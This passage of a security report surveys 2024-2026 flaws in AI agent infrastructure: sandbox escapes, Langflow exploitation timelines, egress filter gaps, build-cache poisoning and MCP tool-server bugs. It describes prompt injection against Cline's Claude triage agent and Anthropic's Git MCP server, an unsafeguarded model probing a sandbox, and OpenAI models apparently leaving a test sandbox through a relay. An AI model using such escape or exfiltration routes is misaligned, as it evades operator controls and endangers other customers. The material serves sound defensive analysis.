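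Wiz then demonstrated a different flaw in the same toolkit at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). An attacker could use a malicious container image to gain full control of the host. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw matters most to companies that rent out graphics cards, because they run containers from many customers on one machine. Updating runc would not have protected them.

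### User-space kernels and virtual machines

Many fewer flaws have been published for gVisor and Firecracker than for Docker. A 2023 gVisor flaw (CVE-2023-7258) let code crash its own sandbox but not escape it. Firecracker had a memory error in 2019 in the channel between guest and host (CVE-2019-18960). Both products expose less code to attack, so they should have fewer flaws, but far fewer people have looked for flaws in them than in Docker. Artifactory had no published flaws in 2025, which is a reason not to read too much into a short record.

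Vercel's bounty, which ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026, provided some of the missing scrutiny. Before it began, the company's chief technology officer had run an open-weight model without safeguards in a Vercel sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a program to search for flaws automatically.

*PwnEscape* describes how Yibelo's team at the security company pwn.ai found a way through the virtual-machine boundary within three days of starting. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was in the Linux kernel's network code, so it also affected other companies' virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers could read the host's memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, but ran code on a host only in laboratory tests. Reading a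 shared host's memory is serious even without running code, because the memory could contain another customer's secrets.

*PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) places the flaw in the host code that processes packets from guests, correcting the first public accounts, which placed it in KVM. KVM and Firecracker could both have been working properly. A description such as "each agent gets its own virtual machine" leaves out the host software that the virtual machines share. Yibelo found no misconfiguration and thought Vercel's sandbox was better protected than the industry norm.

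### Langflow and the twenty hours

These sandboxes protect a host only if the software runs untrusted code inside them. Langflow ran users' Python in its own server process, which also had access to the keys that agents needed for model providers, cloud accounts and databases. Because Langflow's purpose is to run code, its security depended on who could use it to do so.

CVE-2025-3248 allowed anyone who could reach a Langflow server to run code on it, through a function that checked whether code was valid. The security company Horizon3.ai reported the flaw in February 2025. Langflow's developers fixed it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March by requiring a login, and in May CISA listed it as exploited.

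CVE-2026-33017 had the same effect. Langflow lets users publish an agent so that visitors can run it without an account, but the server also accepted a visitor's own version in place of the stored agent, including any code in it. Requiring a login would have broken the feature. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), the researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw on 26 February 2026 and traced it and the earlier one to the same code-running function. He argued that the server should stop accepting visitors' versions altogether.

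Many articles say that attackers exploited this flaw within 20 hours of disclosure, a figure that comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory, which appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. The first attempt, an automated check of whether the server was vulnerable, reached a decoy at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. An attacker first collected a decoy's stored settings, where a real server would keep its keys, almost five hours after that check.

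The first attack came no later than 20 hours after the advisory and may have come earlier, since Sysdig could not have seen attacks on other people's servers or from before its decoys were running. The 20 hours are weak evidence for how fast somebody can turn an advisory into an attack, because attackers may have had five weeks to prepare. Sysdig concluded that they had worked from the advisory alone because no exploit was public, but Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, had described the same flaw, with an outline of an exploit, on 10 February.

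The figure has also been applied to later attacks. *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* (Callahan, 2026) uses it for those of 25 June, which combined this flaw with another one and came more than three months after the March advisory.

Users who reacted on 17 March had no fixed release to install, and the advisory pointed to a development version. The National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database then listed version 1.8.2 as safe, and users asked the developers for a Docker image of it so they could upgrade. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested 1.8.2 for JFrog and found that the attack still worked. They recommended switching to Langflow's nightly build, an automatically built test version.

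The real fix, version 1.9.0, came out on 14 April, according to Penligent, a security vendor. That was 47 days after Srivastava's report and 28 days after the advisory. CISA had added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and given federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fix, six days before its official release. The advisory for the flaw in Langflow's assistant also came out before the fix. It named 1.9.0 as the corrected version on 24 March, three weeks before that version's release, according to CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN338* (2026).

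Sysdig warns that organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches, while attackers need hours. For this flaw, even an organisation that installed every release the day it came out would have been exposed for four weeks after the advisory, unless it used a development version, blocked outside access or switched off public agents.

### A higher score and fewer attacks

Langflow's next widely reported flaw, CVE-2026-55255, let a logged-in user run another user's agent. GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, rated its severity 9.9, compared with 9.3 for CVE-2026-33017. Version 1.9.1 fixed the flaw in the spring, and the advisory followed on 19 June.

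Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, reports the first known attack, which another Sysdig decoy recorded on 25 June. The attacker made two requests using the new flaw and, more than six hours later, about four waves of attempts using the March flaw. Clark says the attacker preferred the March flaw because it took less effort. It needed no account and gave control of the whole server, while the new flaw needed an account and the identifier of another user's agent, which nobody could guess. He puts the number of servers under attack through the March flaw at about 7,000.

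On a company's own server, the higher-scored June flaw therefore added little for an attacker who could already use the March one. On a hosted platform that runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox, an attacker who exploits the March flaw controls only their own sandbox. The June flaw lets an attacker reach other customers without breaking out of the sandbox, because the platform itself runs the victim's agent with the victim's credentials. CISA added the June flaw to the KEV catalog on 7 July with a deadline of 10 July, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) and Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). This time, a fix had been available for weeks before the listing.

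OSV's *PYSEC-2026-243* (2026) describes another way to run code through the feature for public agents (CVE-2026-48519), which the developers fixed in version 1.9.2. Later in 2026, two AhnLab notices titled *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* listed 21 more CVEs in versions up to 1.10.3, several of which let an attacker run code or commands. Each repair seems to have closed one way of reaching the part of Langflow that runs code while leaving others open, much like the partial fixes for archive extraction in package managers.

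n8n has a comparable record, with the dates in a better order. The security company Cyera reported on 9 November 2025 that outsiders could read files on some n8n servers and possibly take them over (CVE-2026-21858, with the maximum score of 10). The developers fixed this in nine days and published the advisory 50 days after that, on 7 January 2026. n8n has not escaped attacks altogether, though. In March 2026 CISA added a different flaw, which let logged-in users run code on the server, to the KEV catalog (CVE-2025-68613).

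### Filters on outgoing traffic

A sandbox can hold its code securely and still let data out. Writing for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) argues this in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* and lists the gaps that researchers had found in sandboxes: name lookups that still worked on a supposedly disconnected machine, an empty list of allowed sites that allowed every site, two components that read the same hostname differently, and a trusted package service that acted as a relay. OpenAI's models used the last of these gaps to leave their test sandbox in July 2026.

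The security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS on 1 September 2025 that code could use DNS lookups to send data out of the code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that AWS now recommends a different network mode to customers who want full control over traffic, and that the damage depends on how many permissions the customer has given the interpreter. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, which restricts programs on a developer's own computer, mishandled empty allowlists. According to its documentation, an empty allowlist would block all network access, but the software allowed all of it.

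Vercel's filter runs on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot alter it. When the code opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the hostname unencrypted. The filter checks that name against the customer's list and, for most permitted sites, lets the traffic through without decrypting it. It can also add a password or key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, much as Anthropic's GitHub proxy does.

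The design protects privacy and avoids breaking ordinary connections, but the filter can check only the hostname the client declares. Vercel acknowledges in its documentation that a permitted hostname does not determine which application behind that address handles the request. Large hosting networks serve many customers from the same addresses, so permission to reach one site can sometimes allow access to others at the same address.

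The security startup AIR disclosed a related weakness on 12 October 2026. Code in a Vercel sandbox could exploit the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server contact one that an attacker controlled. Data could leave this way even though the sandbox had connected only to an approved destination. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that the weakness seemed old and that AIR had found no evidence of attacks but could not rule them out (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data*).

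According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the only public account of its position comes from the company that found the flaw. The difficulty is believable because the second connection starts at somebody else's server, where Vercel's filter cannot detect it. Approving fewer servers would reduce the risk. So would removing an agent's network access once it has installed its packages, as Tuttle had recommended in August.

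### Who installs the fix

A hosted service can protect all its customers in one step. On 25 August 2026, the developers of Next.js, Vercel's web framework, announced two critical flaws that let outsiders run code on a server. Vercel and another hosting company, Netlify, told customers the same day that they didn't need to do anything, according to Firerun's *Next.js Patches Two RCE Bugs, Vercel and Netlify Ship Unaffected* (2026). Companies that ran their own affected servers were exposed until they installed the new version.

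With PwnEscape the difference lasted for weeks. Yibelo credits Vercel with moving quickly to protect its customers and warning other providers. Vercel's chief executive confirmed on 3 October that the bounty had turned up a zero-day. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) noted two days later that there was still no CVE number, list of affected kernels or patch information. Companies running their own microVMs knew a serious flaw existed but could do almost nothing specific about it until the details came out on 15 October. *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the patch on 19 October.

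Customers of a hosted service give up control in return for this speed. A Langflow operator could read the code, test version 1.8.2 or take the server off the internet. In October, Vercel's customers could narrow their lists of approved sites, but they could not repair the filter or check whether Vercel had repaired it.

The CVE catalogue undercounts flaws in hosted services, as it does those in public registries, because a provider that fixes its own service has little reason to request a CVE number. Some providers do so anyway, including Microsoft, which announced in June 2024 that it would issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. The record of attacks also undercounts hosted services, because Sysdig could install Langflow on decoy servers, but an outsider cannot set up a decoy copy of a company's private hosting platform.

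A ranking by number of CVEs would therefore put Langflow far above any hosted code-execution service. Langflow is probably riskier than most, judging by how often strangers could run code on it, but its CVE count is poor evidence of that.

In the table, "none known" describes the position when the flaw became public.

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | Advisory | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
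| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | November 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 31 January 2024 | None known |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | 1 September 2024 | By 26 September 2024; incomplete until February 2025 | By 26 September 2024 | None known |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | February 2025 | 31 March 2025 | April 2025 | KEV catalog, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | May 2025 | By 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2025 | None known |
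| runc, three flaws | Not given | 5 November 2025 | 5 November 2025 | None known |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | 9 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 7 January 2026 | None known |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 26 February 2026, after a public description on 10 February | 14 April 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026, on decoys |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | Not given | Spring 2026 | 19 June 2026 | 25 June 2026, on a decoy |
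| Linux, CVE-2026-99999 | During Vercel's bounty, from 18 August 2026 | By 19 October 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Researchers' own tests |
| Vercel Sandbox filter | Before 12 October 2026 | None by 13 October 2026 | 12 October 2026, by AIR | None known |

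## Build caches and pipelines as a route into releases, 2024 to 2026

Even a securely sandboxed job can affect later jobs if they reuse files it saved. Software projects automatically run separate jobs to test each proposed change, sort new bug reports, and build the finished package and upload it to a public registry. Only the last of these, the release job, needs a credential for publishing under the project's name. Between 2024 and 2026, attackers repeatedly reached that credential from a less privileged job.

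### What a cache carries from one job to the next

Most of the public cases happened on GitHub Actions, which runs such jobs for projects on GitHub. Each job normally starts on a clean machine, so without a cache it would have to download every dependency again. With a cache, the first job saves its folder of dependencies under a name called the cache key, and later jobs with the same key restore that folder. A typical key combines the operating system with a fingerprint of the file that lists the dependencies. According to GitHub's documentation, nobody can edit an entry once it exists, and a job can restore an older entry with a similar key when no key matches exactly.

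The fingerprint is computed from the list of dependencies, not from the saved folder. A matching key shows that an earlier job saved a folder under the same fingerprint, but the folder may not contain the dependencies on the list.

It therefore matters who can write to the cache. GitHub separates entries by branch. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* explains that every branch can read entries from the default branch, the main line of the code. Entries from an outsider's pull request, a proposed change, are normally available only to that pull request, so the release job can't read them.

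The trigger "pull_request_target" was an exception. It starts a workflow (a file of job instructions) when an outsider proposes a change, but runs it with the main project's rights so that the workflow can, for example, label the proposal. If the workflow also runs the outsider's code, that code gets the same rights. Many maintainers knew this, so they gave such workflows no secrets and read-only access to the source. But GitHub issued the credential for writing to the cache separately, whatever permissions the workflow declared, so the outsider's code could still leave files in the cache for the release job to use later.

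The security researcher Adnan Khan described the problem in May 2024 in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*. He says that he, like most developers, had at first considered these restricted workflows safe, and he notes that everything involved was "working as intended". Late that year GitHub stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they had finished, which made an attack harder but did not remove the basic weakness. In March 2026, Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* applied the attack to the web framework Angular, starting from a workflow with almost no rights.

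### Ultralytics and Nx

The first widely reported attack of this kind came seven months after Khan's post. It targeted Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition with almost 60 million downloads. The attacker used a flaw in the library's build workflow to poison the cache and get a cryptocurrency miner into two official releases. According to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, somebody had already reported the flaw. Based on the times in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first release was available for about 12 hours from 4 December 2024 and the second for an hour the next day.

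On 7 December the attacker published two more versions without using the build system. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, attributes this to the project's failure to replace publishing tokens that the attacker had stolen. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found no flaw in the registry.

The same weakness can exist wherever trusted and untrusted builds share a cache. Nx, a build tool for large projects, lets machines share finished build results through a remote cache. In the flaw CVE-2025-36852, a build of an unreviewed pull request could save a false result that a production build later reused. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* points out that encrypting the cache or securing its storage doesn't help, because the result is already false when the build saves it in the normal way. The remedy is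 to keep results from unreviewed code out of any cache that a release build reads. Nx has a commercial interest because it sells a hosted cache, but its reasoning applies equally to GitHub's cache.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which another agent, Anthropic's Claude, read and sorted each new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore try to make Claude run commands by writing them into an issue, an attack known as prompt injection.

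The workflow could only read the source code and edit issues. But it ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives unusually full dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes it; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
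| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version with a token that Cline meant to revoke |

Cline took 39 days to act on a private report, although the response required only half an hour's work. Its developers then deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. Cline now tests the credential itself to confirm that it no longer works.

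The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' machines and changed nothing else. News outlets reported about 4,000 downloads, which Cline neither confirms nor disputes in its post-mortem. Cline says the triage flaw exposed the token but doesn't show how the attacker got it. One of the reports collected by the AI Incident Database calls cache poisoning only "suspected".

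### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that programs use to call models from many providers. Machines that run it often hold keys for several of those providers. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI in an attack that did not involve a cache.

The LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their build pipelines. According to Akamai, a misconfigured "pull_request_target" workflow in the Trivy project let somebody steal an access token in late February. On 19 March, the group TeamPCP used the token to compromise Trivy. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner without pinning it to a specific version, and the scan could read the pipeline's secrets. LiteLLM told its users that the attackers appeared to have obtained its release credentials through the compromised scanner. Malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7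 and 1.82.8 appeared on 24 March. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the same campaign compromised Telnyx, another Python package, three days later.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package and puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. The first report of the malware came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. A widely repeated account gives much lower figures of 46,996 installations and 46 minutes. Both come from a query of PyPI's download data by Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI. Willison repeated them the day Hnyk published them.

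PyPI's figure for the duration of the quarantine is the one to use, because PyPI operates it. Hnyk's count probably covers only part of the period, since the two sources imply fairly similar rates of about 1,000 and 780 downloads a minute. Neither number measures installations, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. It recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions younger than, say, three days. That would have avoided the malicious versions of Ultralytics, Cline and LiteLLM, none of which stayed available for much more than 12 hours. But a cooldown also delays security fixes, and attackers were probing Langflow less than a day after its advisory. PyPI therefore advises pairing cooldowns with a tool that lets security updates through. Such a tool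 relies on advisories to identify those updates, so it would miss a fix released before its advisory.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned the versions of its pipeline tools and stopped releasing for several days. On 30 March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version built in a new pipeline with isolated environments. The project also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts a short-lived credential tied to a particular workflow, so there is no long-lived token that could be stolen or left unrevoked.

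### Malicious releases with valid credentials

TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, already published this way, but on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker combined an unsafe "pull_request_target" workflow with cache poisoning to get into the release job, then took the short-lived credential from the job's memory. The credential was genuine, and nobody had altered the publishing workflow.

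Carta (2026), in *TanStack Compromised*, says that Depi, a startup's paid product that warns of such weaknesses, detected the unsafe configuration on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, and alerted its customers. There was no public notice in that time.

LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, began with the company's experimental platform, on which agents wrote code and opened pull requests. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that an employee accidentally published the platform's master key on 27 May. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform.

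The platform held a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave far more access than agents need to open pull requests. With that access, the attacker stole tokens from two engineers, redirected the release system to a malicious repository, and used one token to request a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but had relaxed the rule that week to release more often. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

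On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the container images stayed up for nearly an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz estimate of 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload.

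A valid signature shows which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the files going into the pipeline were clean or whether an approval came from the engineer who owned the token. Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the later Ultralytics releases and the Cline release, which relied on stolen tokens, but they didn't stop the TanStack attack.

### Why so few of these flaws have a CVE

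Of these cases, only Nx has a CVE number for the underlying weakness. TanStack's CVE number covers the malicious packages. GitHub assigned it on the day of the attack, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 27 May. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the Cline release as a malicious package.

GitHub intended "pull_request_target" to have the main project's rights. Its documentation, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), warns that running untrusted code on this trigger may lead to cache poisoning. On this view, each project that ignores the warning is at fault. A CVE number would also have no affected versions to list, because nobody else installs a project's workflow file. Nx's flaw fits the CVE catalogue better because it concerned software that customers used to build their own caches.

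There is also a reasonable case for calling GitHub's default a vulnerability. Until June 2026, GitHub gave every workflow write access to the cache by default, even those explicitly limited to reading. The CVE Program's rules say that insecure defaults should normally count as vulnerabilities. Even a specialist could misunderstand what the permissions covered, as Khan did at first.

Without a CVE number, a flaw triggers no automatic alert and gets no severity score, and the dates it was reported and fixed are public only if the project publishes them, as Cline did. A search of the CVE catalogue will therefore find very few flaws in build pipelines, however many projects have them. Checking afterwards is also difficult because, according to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log does not record writes to the cache.

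### What GitHub changed

GitHub kept the trigger because projects use it for automation that an ordinary pull request lacks the permissions to perform. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) advised projects to use the trigger only when necessary. From 8 December 2025, GitHub always took the workflow's instructions from the default branch, so an old, unsafe copy on another branch could no longer run. The change did not protect projects whose workflow on the default branch was unsafe.

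GitHub made larger changes after the TanStack attack. On 18 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard download step that blocks the most common unsafe ways of fetching an outsider's code. Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can trigger can still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This came more than two years after Khan's post and about six weeks after the attack. GitHub expected the change to slow down only "a small set" of workflows, so compatibility seems a weak reason for the wait.

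It also proposed a setting, "cache-mode", that would let a project limit a job to reading the cache or block its access entirely. The default would still be full access, to avoid breaking existing workflows. In the discussion, one developer objected that a nightly build with write access could still poison a release, and argued that jobs that publish packages should not use caches at all. Cline had already made that change. In August, setup-uv, a tool that installs Python software in workflows, stopped caching automatically for releases unless a project asks it to (Stillhammer, 2026, *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events*).

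### When agents read issues and start builds

Before Cline added its agent, a stranger who opened an issue could only add text to a list. A program that sorts issues by keyword can safely handle hostile text, provided it never treats the text as a command. An agent with a shell does not reliably separate text from commands. Cline concluded that this setup was equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the agent and said any future automation would have no shell.

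GitHub's June change should block the route from Cline's triage job to its release job, because outsiders can trigger the triage job by opening an issue. It might not block a similar route through an agent that a project runs every night to work through the day's issues. GitHub still lets scheduled workflows write to the shared cache, counting them as trusted because outsiders can't start them, but the agent would be reading text that outsiders wrote. GitHub recommends running agents in its separate "Agentic Workflows", which have their own isolation, and also switching off their cache access.

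Agents that open pull requests need credentials, but LiteLLM gave the agents on its platform too much access. A token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would have been enough. The approvals made with stolen tokens are also a problem for projects that rely on human review of agents' work, because GitHub can check only that a request came with the reviewer's token, not that the reviewer sent it.

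The security company Integrity360 attributes the February break-in at Trivy to an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw. If that is right, an agent found the misconfigured workflow that led, within a month, to the malicious LiteLLM releases. Anyone can read workflow files in public repositories, so a bot can search thousands of them for the same mistake. Maintainers will get no advance warning from a CVE entry.

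## Tool servers and their first published flaws, November 2024 to mid-2026

Cline's issue-sorting agent had a shell, so anyone who could steer it could run any command the machine allowed. A tool server should limit an agent more tightly, because the server's author decides what each function may do. Most published flaws in this area concern servers and clients that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's official software development kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

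### One tool call, step by step

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host runs a client, a component that handles messages to and from that server.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent how many customers signed up last week. The client has already requested the database server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The host gives the model this list along with the question. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The client sends the call to the server, the server runs the query with its own database login, and the host passes the result back to the model. The model only reads and writes text, so the server has to check that the arguments are safe, and the host has to decide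 whether to ask the user before the call runs.

A host can connect to a server in two ways. It can start the server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages through that program's standard input and output (called stdio), or it can contact a server already running at a network address. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, explains that MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application talking to a single local process.

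Adding a local server means giving the host a command that it will run to start the server. The command consists of a program name and its arguments, and usually comes from a configuration file. Several of the flaws below exist because software let the wrong person supply that command.

### Where the protocol checks identity

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a network server can identify its callers. If a client arrives without a token, the server refuses the request and tells the client how to find a login service. The user logs in through a browser and approves the access, and the client receives a token that it sends with every request. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server, because otherwise a token for one service could give access to another. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that developers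 still commonly omit this check.

Authorization is optional in the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which was still current in September. It was also optional in the November 2025 and March 2025 versions. *Model Context Protocol in OCaml* contains a copy of the March version. A server that accepts everybody therefore complies with the protocol. That is sensible for a server that only publishes public documentation, but operators can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling.

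Local servers should not use this login process. They take their credentials from the environment (the settings they receive when they start) and often have the same permissions as the host. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Users have to choose their servers carefully and add a sandbox if they want to confine one.

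The July version also removed sessions. According to Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the client an identifier to send back later. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns developers not to accept such an identifier as proof of who is calling. A similar mistake caused the Langflow flaw that let one user run another user's agent.

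### Two inspectors without a login

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing servers during development. It has a web page for trying out tools and a proxy that connects the page to the servers, according to Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*. The proxy ran on the developer's machine and did not check who was sending it requests. Since it could start local servers, anyone who reached it could make it run a command. A malicious website could do this through the browser of a developer who visited it (CVE-2025-49596).

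GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable with discovering the flaw, and Tenable has published its own account. Lumelsky's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (2025) states that Oligo Security also reported the flaw to Anthropic, and gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. According to GCVE (2025), GitHub reserved the CVE number on 6 June 2025 and published the record on 13 June, so someone had reported the flaw at least a week before the advisory. The advisory named 0.14.1 as the corrected version.

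Seven months later, MCPJam Inspector, another tool for developing MCP servers, had almost the same flaw (CVE-2026-23744). It too started servers on request without a login. By default, it also accepted connections from other machines on the network, so an attacker who could reach it did not have to lure the developer to a website. For this reason, GitLab's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) calls the flaw similar to the earlier one but more severe.

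OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and classes it as missing authentication. The advisory appeared on 16 January 2026, one day after the CVE number was assigned, and listed version 1.4.3 as the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) records that CISA noted the same day that a working demonstration was already public.

Developers use both inspectors on machines that often hold source code and keys, though neither is part of a running agent. The second flaw suggests that MCPJam's developers had not checked their product against a widely reported advisory for its closest equivalent.

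### A flaw in the login step

Some hosts could originally connect only to local servers. The program mcp-remote lets these hosts use remote servers by running locally and forwarding their messages. People had downloaded it more than 437,000 times by the time its flaw became public, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw in mcp-remote exposes AI systems to compromise*.

When mcp-remote connected to a server that required a login, it passed the login page address supplied by the server to the operating system without checking it properly. A malicious server could therefore run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2025-6514). JFrog's Or Peles found the flaw. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (JFrog, 2025) scores it 9.6 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog published the advisory on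 9 July 2025, alongside a longer report, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025). CISA knew of no exploitation that day, according to MITRE's record of the flaw (2025).

In this case the server attacks the client, the reverse of what most advice about protecting supporting services assumes. A company could secure all of its own tool servers and still be exposed if one employee connected to somebody else's. The flaw was in code that supported authorization, so adding a login had created a new way to attack the client. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* now tells developers to accept only web addresses at this step and never to open them through a shell.

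### Cursor's one-time approval

The code editor Cursor asks its user to approve each new MCP server. A project can list its servers in a file in its source repository, which the whole team shares. Until version 1.3, Cursor did not ask again if the file changed. Somebody with write access to the repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command with a malicious one, which Cursor would run without warning (CVE-2025-54136). Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported the flaw for the security company Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*.

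Check Point reported this flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it 13 days later in version 1.3, released on 29 July, according to Cyber Security News. Cursor's release notes did not mention the fix, so users had no particular reason to update quickly until the CVE record appeared three days later, on 1 August (GCVE, 2025). Check Point published its full report on 5 August. Tenable lists the severity as 7.2 and says that nobody exploited the flaw as a zero-day.

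Cursor now asks for approval after any change to the configuration, even an added space. This closes the gap, but users who see the prompt often may stop reading the command before they approve it.

### Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's mcp-server-git gives an agent tools for working with Git. In January 2026, the security company Cyata published three flaws in it. Cyata researcher Yarden Porat explained in The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) that an attacker could exploit them through prompt injection.

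Anthropic's official Git MCP server did not properly enforce the limit on which folders it could work in (CVE-2025-68145). One of its tools could create a repository anywhere on the machine (CVE-2025-68143). Another passed text from the model to Git in a way that let the text act as a command-line option and change what the command did (CVE-2025-68144). According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could delete files or read them into the model's context. The files would not leave the machine directly, but an agent with another tool that can send data out could still leak them.

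If the user had also installed the MCP server for working with files, an attacker could combine the two servers to run code. In *Anthropic quietly fixed flaws in its Git MCP server*, Porat calls this a "toxic combination" of servers that each look safe alone. Such a problem doesn't fit well in the CVE catalogue, because each entry describes a weakness in one product. A company that reviews its tool servers one at a time could also miss it.

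Cyata reported the three flaws in June and July 2025, and Anthropic had fixed them all by version 2025.12.18, according to SecurityWeek. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists an earlier fix for one of them, in the tool that created repositories, in version 2025.9.25. If the version numbers are release dates, as they appear to be, that fix took about three months and the others five or six. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports no evidence of attacks.

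GitLab lists another flaw in the same server, a path traversal in the tool that prepares files for saving. Version 2026.1.14 fixed it four weeks after the December release. Package managers have also had partial fixes for flaws in archive extraction.

The repair may have been slow partly because the maintainers saw the server as a teaching example. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the project's example servers describes them as educational and not ready for production, and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. Journalists and researchers call the same software Anthropic's "official" server, and users probably see it that way too. The exclusion also means that the public record has no report dates for flaws in these servers, because nobody can report them privately.

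### The dispute over local commands

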